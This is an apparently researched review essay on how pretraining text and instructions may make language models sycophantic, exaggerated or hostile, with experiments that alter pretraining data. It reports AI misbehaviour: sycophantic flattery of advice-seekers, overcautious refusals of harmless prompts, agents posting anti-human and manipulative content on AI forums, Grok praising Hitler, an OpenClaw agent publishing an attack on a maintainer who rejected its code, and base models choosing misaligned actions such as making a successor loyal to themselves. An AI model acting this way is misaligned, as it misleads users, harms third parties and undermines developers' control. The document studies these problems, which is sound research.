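When people ask for personal advice, models often go beyond charity into sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how far a model protects the asker's self-image. They compared eight models' advice with human advice on 3,027 open-ended questions.

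| Behavior in the answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the asker emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, not changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the asker's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with eleven models, found that the models affirmed askers' actions about 50 percent more than people did. The human answers came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies. They were therefore often written in the setting that worries critics of web data, but the models did not reproduce their bluntness.

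Both studies also used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. When the community had blamed the poster, models cleared them in 42 percent of cases in the first study and 51 percent in the second. Because both figures cover only these posts, every disagreement with the community counts as siding with the poster. A fair model would therefore look sycophantic if Reddit users judge strangers too harshly.

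In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used a part of ELEPHANT that depends less on the crowd being right. The model reads the same conflict twice, told once by each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother tells her version. A model that finds neither of them at fault has probably just agreed with whoever was speaking.

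DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of pairs in the version for software developers, but in only 43.0 percent in the consumer app. ChatGPT-5.3, by contrast, was 24 percentage points more likely to clear both sides in the app. The four newer models were still sycophantic, with rates across all four of the study's measures ranging from 45 to 68 percent in the developer versions and from 57 to 82 percent in the apps.

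Even this test has a weakness, because the two versions aren't equally neutral. The mother describes her evening as "much-needed," and a person who read only her side might also find her not at fault. Having different people judge each version would show how much of the inconsistency comes from how the stories are told.

Siding with the asker can also mean being unfair to someone else. One user asked DeepSeek whether it was wrong to dislike how close their best friend was to their ex-boyfriend. It replied that there is an unspoken code among friends and that "your friend is currently breaking it." Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that a model they had made sycophantic was less likely to mention the other person's perspective than one they had made less sycophantic.

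A warm assistant could therefore still pass on the uncharitable views about flatmates and relatives that are common on advice forums. ELEPHANT doesn't score how answers treat the absent person, but researchers could reuse the paired stories to test whether the model attributes worse motives to that person than people do.

Post-training is again the most likely source of the sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that the preference data used in post-training tends to reward it, and participants in the follow-up study rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality. The instructions companies add to their apps may also matter, since results differed between apps and developer access, but Klem and Peters could not isolate the effect of those instructions.

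### Imitations that overshoot the original

The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from models writing as someone else. Nudo and colleagues selected 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 American presidential election and had six models reply to the same tweets those users had answered. The models received only the user's estimated political leaning in one condition, and the user's name, bio and 30 of their tweets in the other.

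Adding the tweets made the imitations more consistent but also more extreme. When DeepSeek wrote as a Republican user, its replies were recognizably pro-Republican about 45 percent of the time with only the user's leaning and 95 percent of the time with the tweets. When it wrote as politically neutral users, its replies were neutral 71 percent of the time without the tweets and 13 percent of the time with them.

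The models also overused hashtags and emojis, including partisan ones. About 4 percent of real tweets included a hashtag and about 13 percent included an emoji, while each appeared in over 49 percent of replies from one Mistral model. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in people's, and hashtags such as #MAGA were up to 10 to 15 times as common.

Nudo and colleagues ranked the toxicity of each reply against that of the 30 tweets in its prompt, so a reply at least as toxic as 27 of them would be at the 90th percentile. For most models, replies were concentrated in the upper half, whereas replies that matched the user's usual tone would be spread fairly evenly across the percentiles. Replies from Google's models peaked at the 100th percentile, which means that many were at least as toxic as the user's most toxic tweet in the prompt.

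Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to training rather than the prompt. They argue that models learn to give extra weight to slogans and labels because these words help predict the surrounding text. But the standard training penalty weights every token equally, and the study didn't compare models with different training.

The prompt may well have contributed. In it, the researchers told the model that the bio reflected "your ideology, and your values" and should guide its tone. A person given the same instructions might also exaggerate. The researchers varied how much the prompt revealed about the user but didn't test a version that played down politics.

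Finished models are also trained to follow instructions, so they may treat a few partisan tweets as an instruction to sound partisan. To help separate these explanations, researchers could give a base model the 30 tweets with no instructions and let it write the next one. If it also exaggerated, pretraining would probably be the cause. Researchers could also ask people to imitate users from the same tweets, to see whether people caricature strangers too.

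The stereotype probably comes from web text, whatever causes the overshoot, because a model needs training on a great many partisan posts to learn which emoji goes with which party. But the model is playing a role here, so the result doesn't show that the Assistant exaggerates when it speaks for itself.

### Science summaries that claim too much

Summarizing tests the Assistant in its ordinary role. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries drew broader conclusions. Overall, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were twice as high for summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves.

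The odds were about 2.6 times as high as for the original abstracts with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, 9 times with ChatGPT-4o and 39 times with Llama 3.3. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close.

Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at experts' summaries of medical articles, written for physicians. These summaries were not significantly broader in their conclusions than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

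Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and ChatGPT-4o's rate of overgeneralizing medical abstracts rose from 45 to 60 percent. Setting the randomness of the models' word choice to its lowest level, instead of the usual one, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent.

The models also overgeneralized when simply asked for a summary, so prompting affects the problem but doesn't explain it. Web text alone is a poor explanation too. The developers could all draw on much the same public web, yet their models differed greatly, and Llama became far worse between versions 2 and 3.3. Differences in post-training seem a more likely cause, perhaps because graders prefer simple, confident summaries, but the study didn't test this.

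The most common change in the summaries was from a statement about the particular group studied to a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective." Encyclopedias and textbooks are full of such sentences, which are justified there because they report what many studies have established. If pretraining does contribute to this change, these reference works are a better place to look first than forum arguments.

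The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the test is worth repeating on current models. Including base models would be even more informative. Researchers could give a base model an abstract followed by the opening words of a summary and check whether it omits the limits on the finding as often as the finished model does.

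## Models observed among other posters and in public use

If pretraining taught models to behave like people on forums, this behavior should be easiest to see when models post on forums. Models now post on networks built for AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) and on X, where the chatbot Grok replies to users who tag it. But someone has usually told these models what character to play, and their input also includes posts by other people or agents. A hostile post could therefore come from pretraining, the instructions, the surrounding posts, or all three.

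### Chirper's AI agents

Chirper is a social network similar to X on which every member is an AI agent. Most agents start with a "backstory" that describes their personality. Software repeatedly prompts each agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying or following another agent, and keeps a record of the agent's past actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

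They scored the posts with Perspective API and counted those above 0.5 as toxic. By that standard, 31 percent of the agents (9,813) posted something toxic at least once. The average agent wrote about 220 posts, so a toxic rate of only 0.17 percent per post would be enough to produce that share. The real rate is probably higher, because some agents wrote far more posts than others. People don't clearly do better on this measure. Lee and colleagues used a similar cut-off and found that a similar share of the Reddit accounts they studied had posted a severely toxic comment.

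Toxic posts didn't reliably get more engagement, which Hashemi and Macy measured as the sum of likes, views and comments. They found that agents with at least one toxic post got somewhat more engagement than agents with none. But 80 percent of the agents with toxic posts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20 percent got far more on their toxic ones.

Toxic agents also clustered together less than toxic people do. Hashemi and Macy measured this with a coefficient that is 0 if accounts follow each other regardless of toxicity and 1 if they follow only accounts of similar toxicity. It was 0.064 on Chirper, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two networks of Twitter users from an earlier study. When they included only agents that had posted something toxic either never or at least four times, the coefficient rose to 0.10, still below both Twitter figures.

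Posts about humans were among the most toxic, with hashtags such as #KillAllHumans, although some used #SaveHumanity. The agents' backstories had little to do with this subject, so it probably didn't come directly from their instructions. The agents may have picked it up from each other, since agents that followed one another wrote more and more alike over time. Or it may have come from pretraining, but stories about murderous machines are a more obvious source than rude forum posts.

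Comparing the toxicity of the 4,805 agents that had no backstory to that of the rest would help separate the effect of instructions from the models' own tendencies. Hashemi and Macy did test one instruction, asking 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share such a post again, after telling half of them to consider the harm it might do. That half was 43 percent less willing. The answers may not match what the agents would post, but they suggest that a short prompt can weaken the tendency considerably.

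### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modeled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a model act on its owner's behalf. These agents regularly download a list of instructions from Moltbook and carry them out. Within days of the forum's opening, posts declaring humanity obsolete made headlines around the world.

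People were involved in much of this activity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that journalists found people could post directly as any agent. Li then looked for human involvement in the timing of posts, reasoning that an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted regularly enough to seem autonomous, and 54.8 percent posted so irregularly that a person had probably intervened. Li couldn't trace any of the six viral phenomena examined to a clearly autonomous agent.

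The timing method may overestimate human involvement. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that Moltbook changed the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, during the two weeks Li studied. An agent that followed both schedules could therefore look irregular. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a Moltbook post is a model's spontaneous behavior.

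Zerhoudi and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of what agents posted. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and classified about 2.5 million of them by similarity to examples that two experts had labeled.

| Label | What it covers | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral discussion | 39.2% |
| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration, mild provocation | 33.3% |
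| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | Flattery or fear used to persuade, anti-human rhetoric | 17.3% |
| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2% |

Insults and harassment were therefore rare, even without effective moderation. The last two categories were much larger, but they partly reflect what owners use their agents for. Nearly half of the items about economics were malicious, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents two dedicated spam campaigns on the site. Ten accounts produced 20.5 percent of all toxic, manipulative and malicious items.

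The classification is also questionable in places. It labeled only 0.22 percent of political items as safe and 35.6 percent as toxic, possibly because a method based on similarity of meaning learned to treat politics itself as a sign of toxicity.

Of the toxic comments, 29.8 percent appeared under toxic posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider this low and infer that the hostility often came from the commenter, not the post. But if toxic posts were about as rare as toxic items overall, we would expect only about 3 percent by chance. Agents may well have adapted to the tone of the post they were replying to, although the labels could also match because the comment and post shared a subject.

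Comparisons with Reddit suggest that the agents were milder than people. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared word counts and found over 75 percent less anger on Moltbook. Polite words were also 68 to 75 percent rarer, so the agents weren't simply more courteous. Words expressing certainty were 20 to 43 percent rarer, which doesn't support the idea that agents overstate their claims, but hedging words were rarer too. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) measured the highest toxicity in human Reddit discussions and the lowest on Moltbook, with models told to play particular personas in between. However, the Moltbook and Reddit threads covered different topics, and agents often turned a conversation to AI identity, which may attract fewer insults than human quarrels do.

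Zerhoudi and colleagues also used changes in Moltbook's instructions as natural experiments. Daily posts fell by 48 percent after the site told agents not to post just because it had been a while. But a flattering tone persisted through all six changes they studied, and they attribute it to the models themselves. If they are right, these models' default manner on a forum is closer to sycophancy than to hostility.

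### Grok's replies on X

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts among real people, often in political arguments. For *@GROKSET* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09 percent) as toxic, obscene, insulting or sexually explicit, and three people then read every flagged reply. In most of them, Grok was either playing a character on request or mirroring abusive language. One such request was to translate a politician's condolences in the style of Snoop Dogg, with added curses.

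These figures suggest how Grok usually behaved, but even a large sample can miss the worst behavior. The classifier found no threats or identity attacks, even though the period includes July 8, 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed serious failures before they collected the data, and they happened to sample fewer conversations in July. An incident can show that a model is capable of such behavior, but estimating how often it occurs requires a sample that includes the deleted posts.

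xAI blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and said that the underlying language model was not at fault. It gave more detail in a statement on Grok's account, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced (Willison, 2025). By running experiments on Grok's instructions, xAI had traced the behavior to three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are "politically correct." Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

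This is good evidence that the instructions and the surrounding posts triggered the behavior, because xAI, unlike outsiders, could change the instructions and see what happened. But the company had a reason to prefer an explanation that cleared its model, and the explanation doesn't rule out a role for pretraining. None of the three lines mentions Hitler. A model can reply "just like a human" on X only if it has learned how people there write, and the instructions may have led it to reproduce some of the worst of what it had learned.

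Grok's post-training must also have allowed it to follow the instructions that far. Giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models would show how much depended on Grok itself. If all of them praised Hitler, the instructions would be the main problem. If only Grok did, its training would need closer study, though the test still wouldn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

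### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal, saying the task was for human contributors. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking the decision. Shambaugh describes this in a series of posts called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

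The agent's own summary, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reads Shambaugh's motives uncharitably. It describes the attack as a "counterattack" and attributes Shambaugh's decision to "ego and insecurity," which nothing in Shambaugh's note supports. According to Shambaugh, matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code so that volunteers aren't overwhelmed. Shambaugh had also written up this task as practice for beginners, which took longer than making the change would have. The summary is also melodramatic, calling the dispute over a few lines of code a "full-on public battle."

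The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which Shambaugh published in full. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down if it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, and described giving the agent very little guidance, with replies such as "respond how you want."

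The agent may have written some of the combative lines itself, since OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI. Shambaugh bases the first possibility partly on activity records, which show that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of nearly continuous work. The records don't include any private messages from the operator.

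The instructions are the most obvious cause because they called for much of the attitude in the post, but they contained nothing about attacking people on a blog for rejecting code. Programmers have been writing angry posts about open-source projects for years, and a model trained on the web has probably learned the genre. The rejection itself and whatever the agent had read or written beforehand may also have made such a post a likely continuation.

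The operator also switched between models from several companies, so outsiders can't tell which one wrote the attack, let alone what was in its pretraining data. Researchers could give several known models the same file and the same rejection hundreds of times, with and without the combative lines, and count the attacks. Anthropic's laboratory tests of blackmail can be repeated in this way, unlike a single event on the open web.

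### Complaints about AI and models that expect criticism

In the Hard Fork podcast episode *Will ChatGPT Ads Change OpenAI?* (January 23, 2026), Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who works on Claude's character, described a subtler way that online writing might affect models. In remarks quoted in Rude Vulture's *Anthropic Researcher Warns*, Askell says that models learn about themselves from online complaints that they aren't good enough at coding or fail at math. "It's all very negative," Askell says.

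Later reports connect this to the behavior of newer Claude models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'* quotes Askell as saying that these models can fall into "criticism spirals," in which they expect a critical user from the start and become overcautious, apologetic or too ready to agree. The phrase seems to come from a question-and-answer session summarized in TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare*. Askell also described the older Claude Opus 3 as more secure.

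Askell's observation is informed, since few people have worked as closely with Claude, but neither her remarks nor the reports cite a controlled test. The proposed cause is plausible because more people have written and complained about Claude since Opus 3 came out. But newer models have also had different post-training, which could make them more apologetic on its own. Askell says that harsh messages from a user bring out the same defensive behavior, so the conversation itself also matters.

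If Askell is right, negative posts have made Claude meeker rather than more hostile, though it is still mildly uncharitable to expect criticism from a user who has offered none. The complaints needn't be disinhibited to have this effect. People whose code works seldom post about it, so a model could learn to expect dissatisfied users even if every complaint it read was polite and accurate.

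## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Researchers have compared models pretrained on versions of a corpus that differ in their toxic text or their text about AI, but I know of no such experiment on ordinary online argument. Their results suggest that toxic text makes a base model more toxic, but that removing it can make the model worse at recognizing hostility and harder to correct.

Developers can remove, label, or rewrite unwanted text, give some sources more weight than others, or add examples of the behavior they want.

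### Removing toxic text

The simplest method is to score each document for toxicity and drop those above a cut-off. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tried this on C4, a cleaned Common Crawl corpus, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They scored documents with Perspective API, applied cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.3, and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version.

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text. They were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even though Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned every model on labeled examples before testing it. A cut-off of 0.5 removed 24 percent of the corpus and lowered question-answering scores by 2 percent on average. Some of that loss may come from having less training text. But when the researchers removed the least toxic 8 percent instead, scores rose by 1.7 percent, and the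 resulting model was the best at identifying toxicity.

Filtering for quality can make a model's output more toxic. Longpre and colleagues also tested a classifier that Google used for its PaLM model, which gives high scores to pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing low-scoring pages improved most abilities but increased toxicity. Removing the highest-scoring pages also increased toxicity, so a single quality score can't explain the effect. The classifier did give toxic documents higher scores on average than non-toxic ones, and in a second corpus, the Pile, books were high in quality but also the most toxic kind of source.

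Filters also remove some people's writing more than others'. The original C4 left out every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this filter removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English.

Newer filters have a similar bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as a model of good writing. These figures rely on a program that guesses dialect from word choice, but native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 documents they checked that it had labeled African American Language.

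The text left after filtering can misrepresent the people who speak the dialect. The annotators thought 51 percent of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A model trained on such text may misjudge the tone of real speakers, so a filter meant to reduce hostility could lead the model to treat them less charitably.

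### Leaving out whole sources

Removing forums and social media altogether would address the worry about online discourse more directly. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on the Pile, which combines 22 sources, leaving out one group of sources at a time. The table shows the percentage change in toxic output and in the ability to identify toxicity, compared with a model trained on the full Pile.

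| Left out | Share of the corpus | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sources | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −0.4 |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| OpenWeb, a collection of web pages | 6.9% | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 |

Leaving out social sources made almost no difference and seemed to matter less than leaving out books. But the social sources were a tiny part of the corpus, and Common Crawl contains plenty of discussion too. The results are also noisy, as most of the drop for books comes from one of three tests, in which the change was smaller than the margin of error. The experiment gives no sign that forum text is a special source of hostility, but it is too weak to rule that out.

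A finer method is to weight each sentence by how harmless it seems. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, multiplied each sentence's contribution to training by

exp(R / β),

where R is higher for less toxic sentences and β controls how much the score matters. This reduced toxicity only slightly and harmed the model's general abilities. One likely reason is that the model still learns to imitate a toxic sentence, just less strongly.

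### Whether the effects survive later training

Some early evidence suggested that later training might erase the effects of changing the corpus, which would make the change pointless. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied social stereotypes in RoBERTa, a pretrained model that developers adapt to tasks such as classifying text. They altered the model in several ways before fine-tuning it to guess people's occupations from online biographies or to flag toxic comments.

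One alteration reduced the model's association of occupations with "he" or "she," but after fine-tuning, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography had originally used "he" as when it had used "she." A version without any pretraining had much the same disparities. In a statistical analysis, the fine-tuning data explained most of them. But balancing that data didn't remove the pretrained model's disparities, so pretraining still had some influence.

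Steed and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers rather than its pretraining text, and they fine-tuned it on over 400,000 biographies for the occupation task alone. By contrast, an assistant has to respond to far more varied situations than its post-training can cover, so its pretraining may matter more. More recent experiments have changed the pretraining text itself and found effects that survive later training, though not always in the expected direction.

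### Toxic text that makes correction easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the pretraining data of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They combined C4 with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restraint. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each of the resulting corpora, which ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

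They expected toxic text to give the model a clearer concept of toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is the direction for one concept, scaled to length 1. If a concept is badly entangled, suppressing it also disturbs others. In a toy model that had to fit 12 artificial concepts into four dimensions, rare concepts became less entangled as their share of the training data grew.

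The full-sized models showed a related pattern. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between words. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate.

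The researchers then compared how toxic the models' writing was before and after four kinds of correction: a prompt asking for respectful output, training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering the model's activations away from toxicity. The table gives Perspective API scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, whose prompts concern minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of unfinished passages from the web.

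| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

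Before correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was clearly more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, which supports the basic worry about hostile training text. After every correction, it was the less toxic of the two. The difference was small when the correction used example answers but large when it used pairs of answers. The steered models were least toxic when roughly 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that share, their toxicity rose but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text.

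The evidence that toxic text reduces the side effects of correction is weaker. Strong steering raised the next-word prediction loss from 2.60 to 2.88 in the model trained without 4chan text, and from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 10 percent 4chan text. Steering at the same strength therefore did more damage to the 4chan-trained model, which supposedly had the cleaner concept of toxicity. But that model needed less steering to reach a given toxicity score, which gave it a clear advantage on ToxiGen and only a slight one on RealToxicityPrompts.

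The models were small, and even 5 percent 4chan text is far more than an ordinary corpus probably contains. Posts from 4chan are also unusually easy to recognize as hostile. A model may not form an equally clear concept of condescension or of reading people uncharitably.

Toxic text could also make a corrected model easier to corrupt again. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a small artificial system in which each task has a wanted and an unwanted version. The researchers varied the share of unwanted data in pretraining, trained the model toward the wanted versions, and then trained it to misbehave on a narrow task. With more unwanted data in pretraining, the misbehavior spread further to other tasks, rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the change on the narrow task. Li and colleagues did not test for this, but they did run an automated search for prompts that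 draw out harmful answers. Under strong steering, this attack succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the model pretrained with 4chan text and 46 percent against the model pretrained without it.

### Labeling, rewriting and commenting on bad text

If models benefit from seeing toxic text, developers may do better to mark it as bad than to remove it. Korbak and colleagues tested this with models of 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

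Adding the markers throughout pretraining cut the average toxicity of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, with little loss of ability. Korbak and colleagues also tried pretraining normally on the first half, or the first 90 percent, of the data and adding the markers only after that. Both gave worse results, even though half or a tenth of all training is far more than developers usually used for fine-tuning at the time. However, the same classifier chose the markers and graded the output, which is the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues criticize. Korbak and colleagues note that Google later got good results with PaLM 2 by marking only a fraction of the pretraining text.

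In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain the danger or give context. In one example, a page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

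Researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all standard safety training. Afterwards, all the models refused almost every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless math problems, which is known to weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
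| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages gave the worst result. Adding warning labels and a method of choosing words that avoids text likely to lead to a warning label reduced compliance to about 8 percent. With the labels added only during fine-tuning, compliance was about 30 percent.

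These results bear on online disinhibition only indirectly, because a model that complies with a request for malware isn't being hostile or uncharitable. Refusals of harmless requests are more relevant, because they may happen when a model misreads the user's intentions. Maini and colleagues found no increase in such refusals. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that, in a different test, Maini's finished model refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6 to 17.2 percent for the paper's own models of the same size. With the paper's post-training instead, Maini's base model refused 17.3 percent, so most of the excess probably came from post-training.

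In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same rewritten text to study timing. They pretrained models on safe text alone and added the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Among the base models, the one that never saw this material was the least safe in ordinary use. Starting after 20 or 60 percent usually worked better than starting immediately. Models that started earlier also saw more of the added material, but seeing more didn't consistently make them safer, so timing itself seems to matter.

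Another option is to keep the bad text and add comments to it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserted short first-person reflections into about 10 percent of documents, each assessing the preceding text against a written set of values. The reflections added only about half a percent to the training text. The largest models had three billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

The researchers then gave the models moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Models that had seen the reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option less often than ordinary models, by about 2 points in the smaller models and 18 points in the larger ones. Removing harmful documents, or adding reflections only near the end of pretraining, did not produce this improvement. Third-person comments had little effect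 on how well the smaller models followed the written values, which suggests that a model has to learn the judgment as its own.

This method could work well for uncharitable writing, because a comment can point out a fault that a toxicity filter would miss. In the thread about bread machines, a comment could note that the first poster may know good bread and simply disagree. Nobody has tested whether such comments would make a model more charitable.

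### Adding examples of good behavior

The largest of these experiments also found the strongest effect from adding text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave worse because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
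- For the filtered model, they removed documents that mentioned AI or malicious nonhuman minds, about 9 percent of the corpus, and repeated other documents to fill the gap.
- For the other two, they added machine-written documents to the unfiltered text, making up about 1 percent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems choosing harmful actions, and the other's showed them choosing good ones in similar situations.

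The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

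| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI, including in situations the added documents hadn't covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The model trained on them chose the misaligned action 51 percent of the time, almost exactly the 50 percent that random guessing would produce, and misaligned choices did not increase in the held-back scenarios. The filtered model's improvement is also hard to attribute to the removal of negative stories, because the filter removed neutral and positive text about AI too. Tice and colleagues did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance, because pretraining was too expensive.

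All four models then went through identical post-training on about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with good examples. Post-training even made the model with good examples slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxicity rather than an AI's own ambitions.

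The model with bad examples ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one, but not as well as the one with good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier for post-training to target. Timing mattered here too, since some of the harm lasted through post-training when they added bad examples only late in pretraining.

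This experiment varied the pretraining text about AI, while the amount of quarrelsome talk about other subjects stayed roughly the same. It therefore shows that pretraining text can influence a finished model's choices, but not that rude or uncharitable posts do. The documents also described the role the model would later play. Forum threads describe people, so they might affect the assistant less.

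Adding good examples modestly lowered the average score across seven tests of ability, from 49 percent for the unfiltered model to between 45 and 47 percent. The examples also did not protect against the emergent misalignment that can follow narrow training on bad behavior.

### The cost of testing quarrelsome text directly

Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs each took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Li and colleagues' smaller runs each took less than 200 hours, but models that small can't show much about how a capable assistant treats people.

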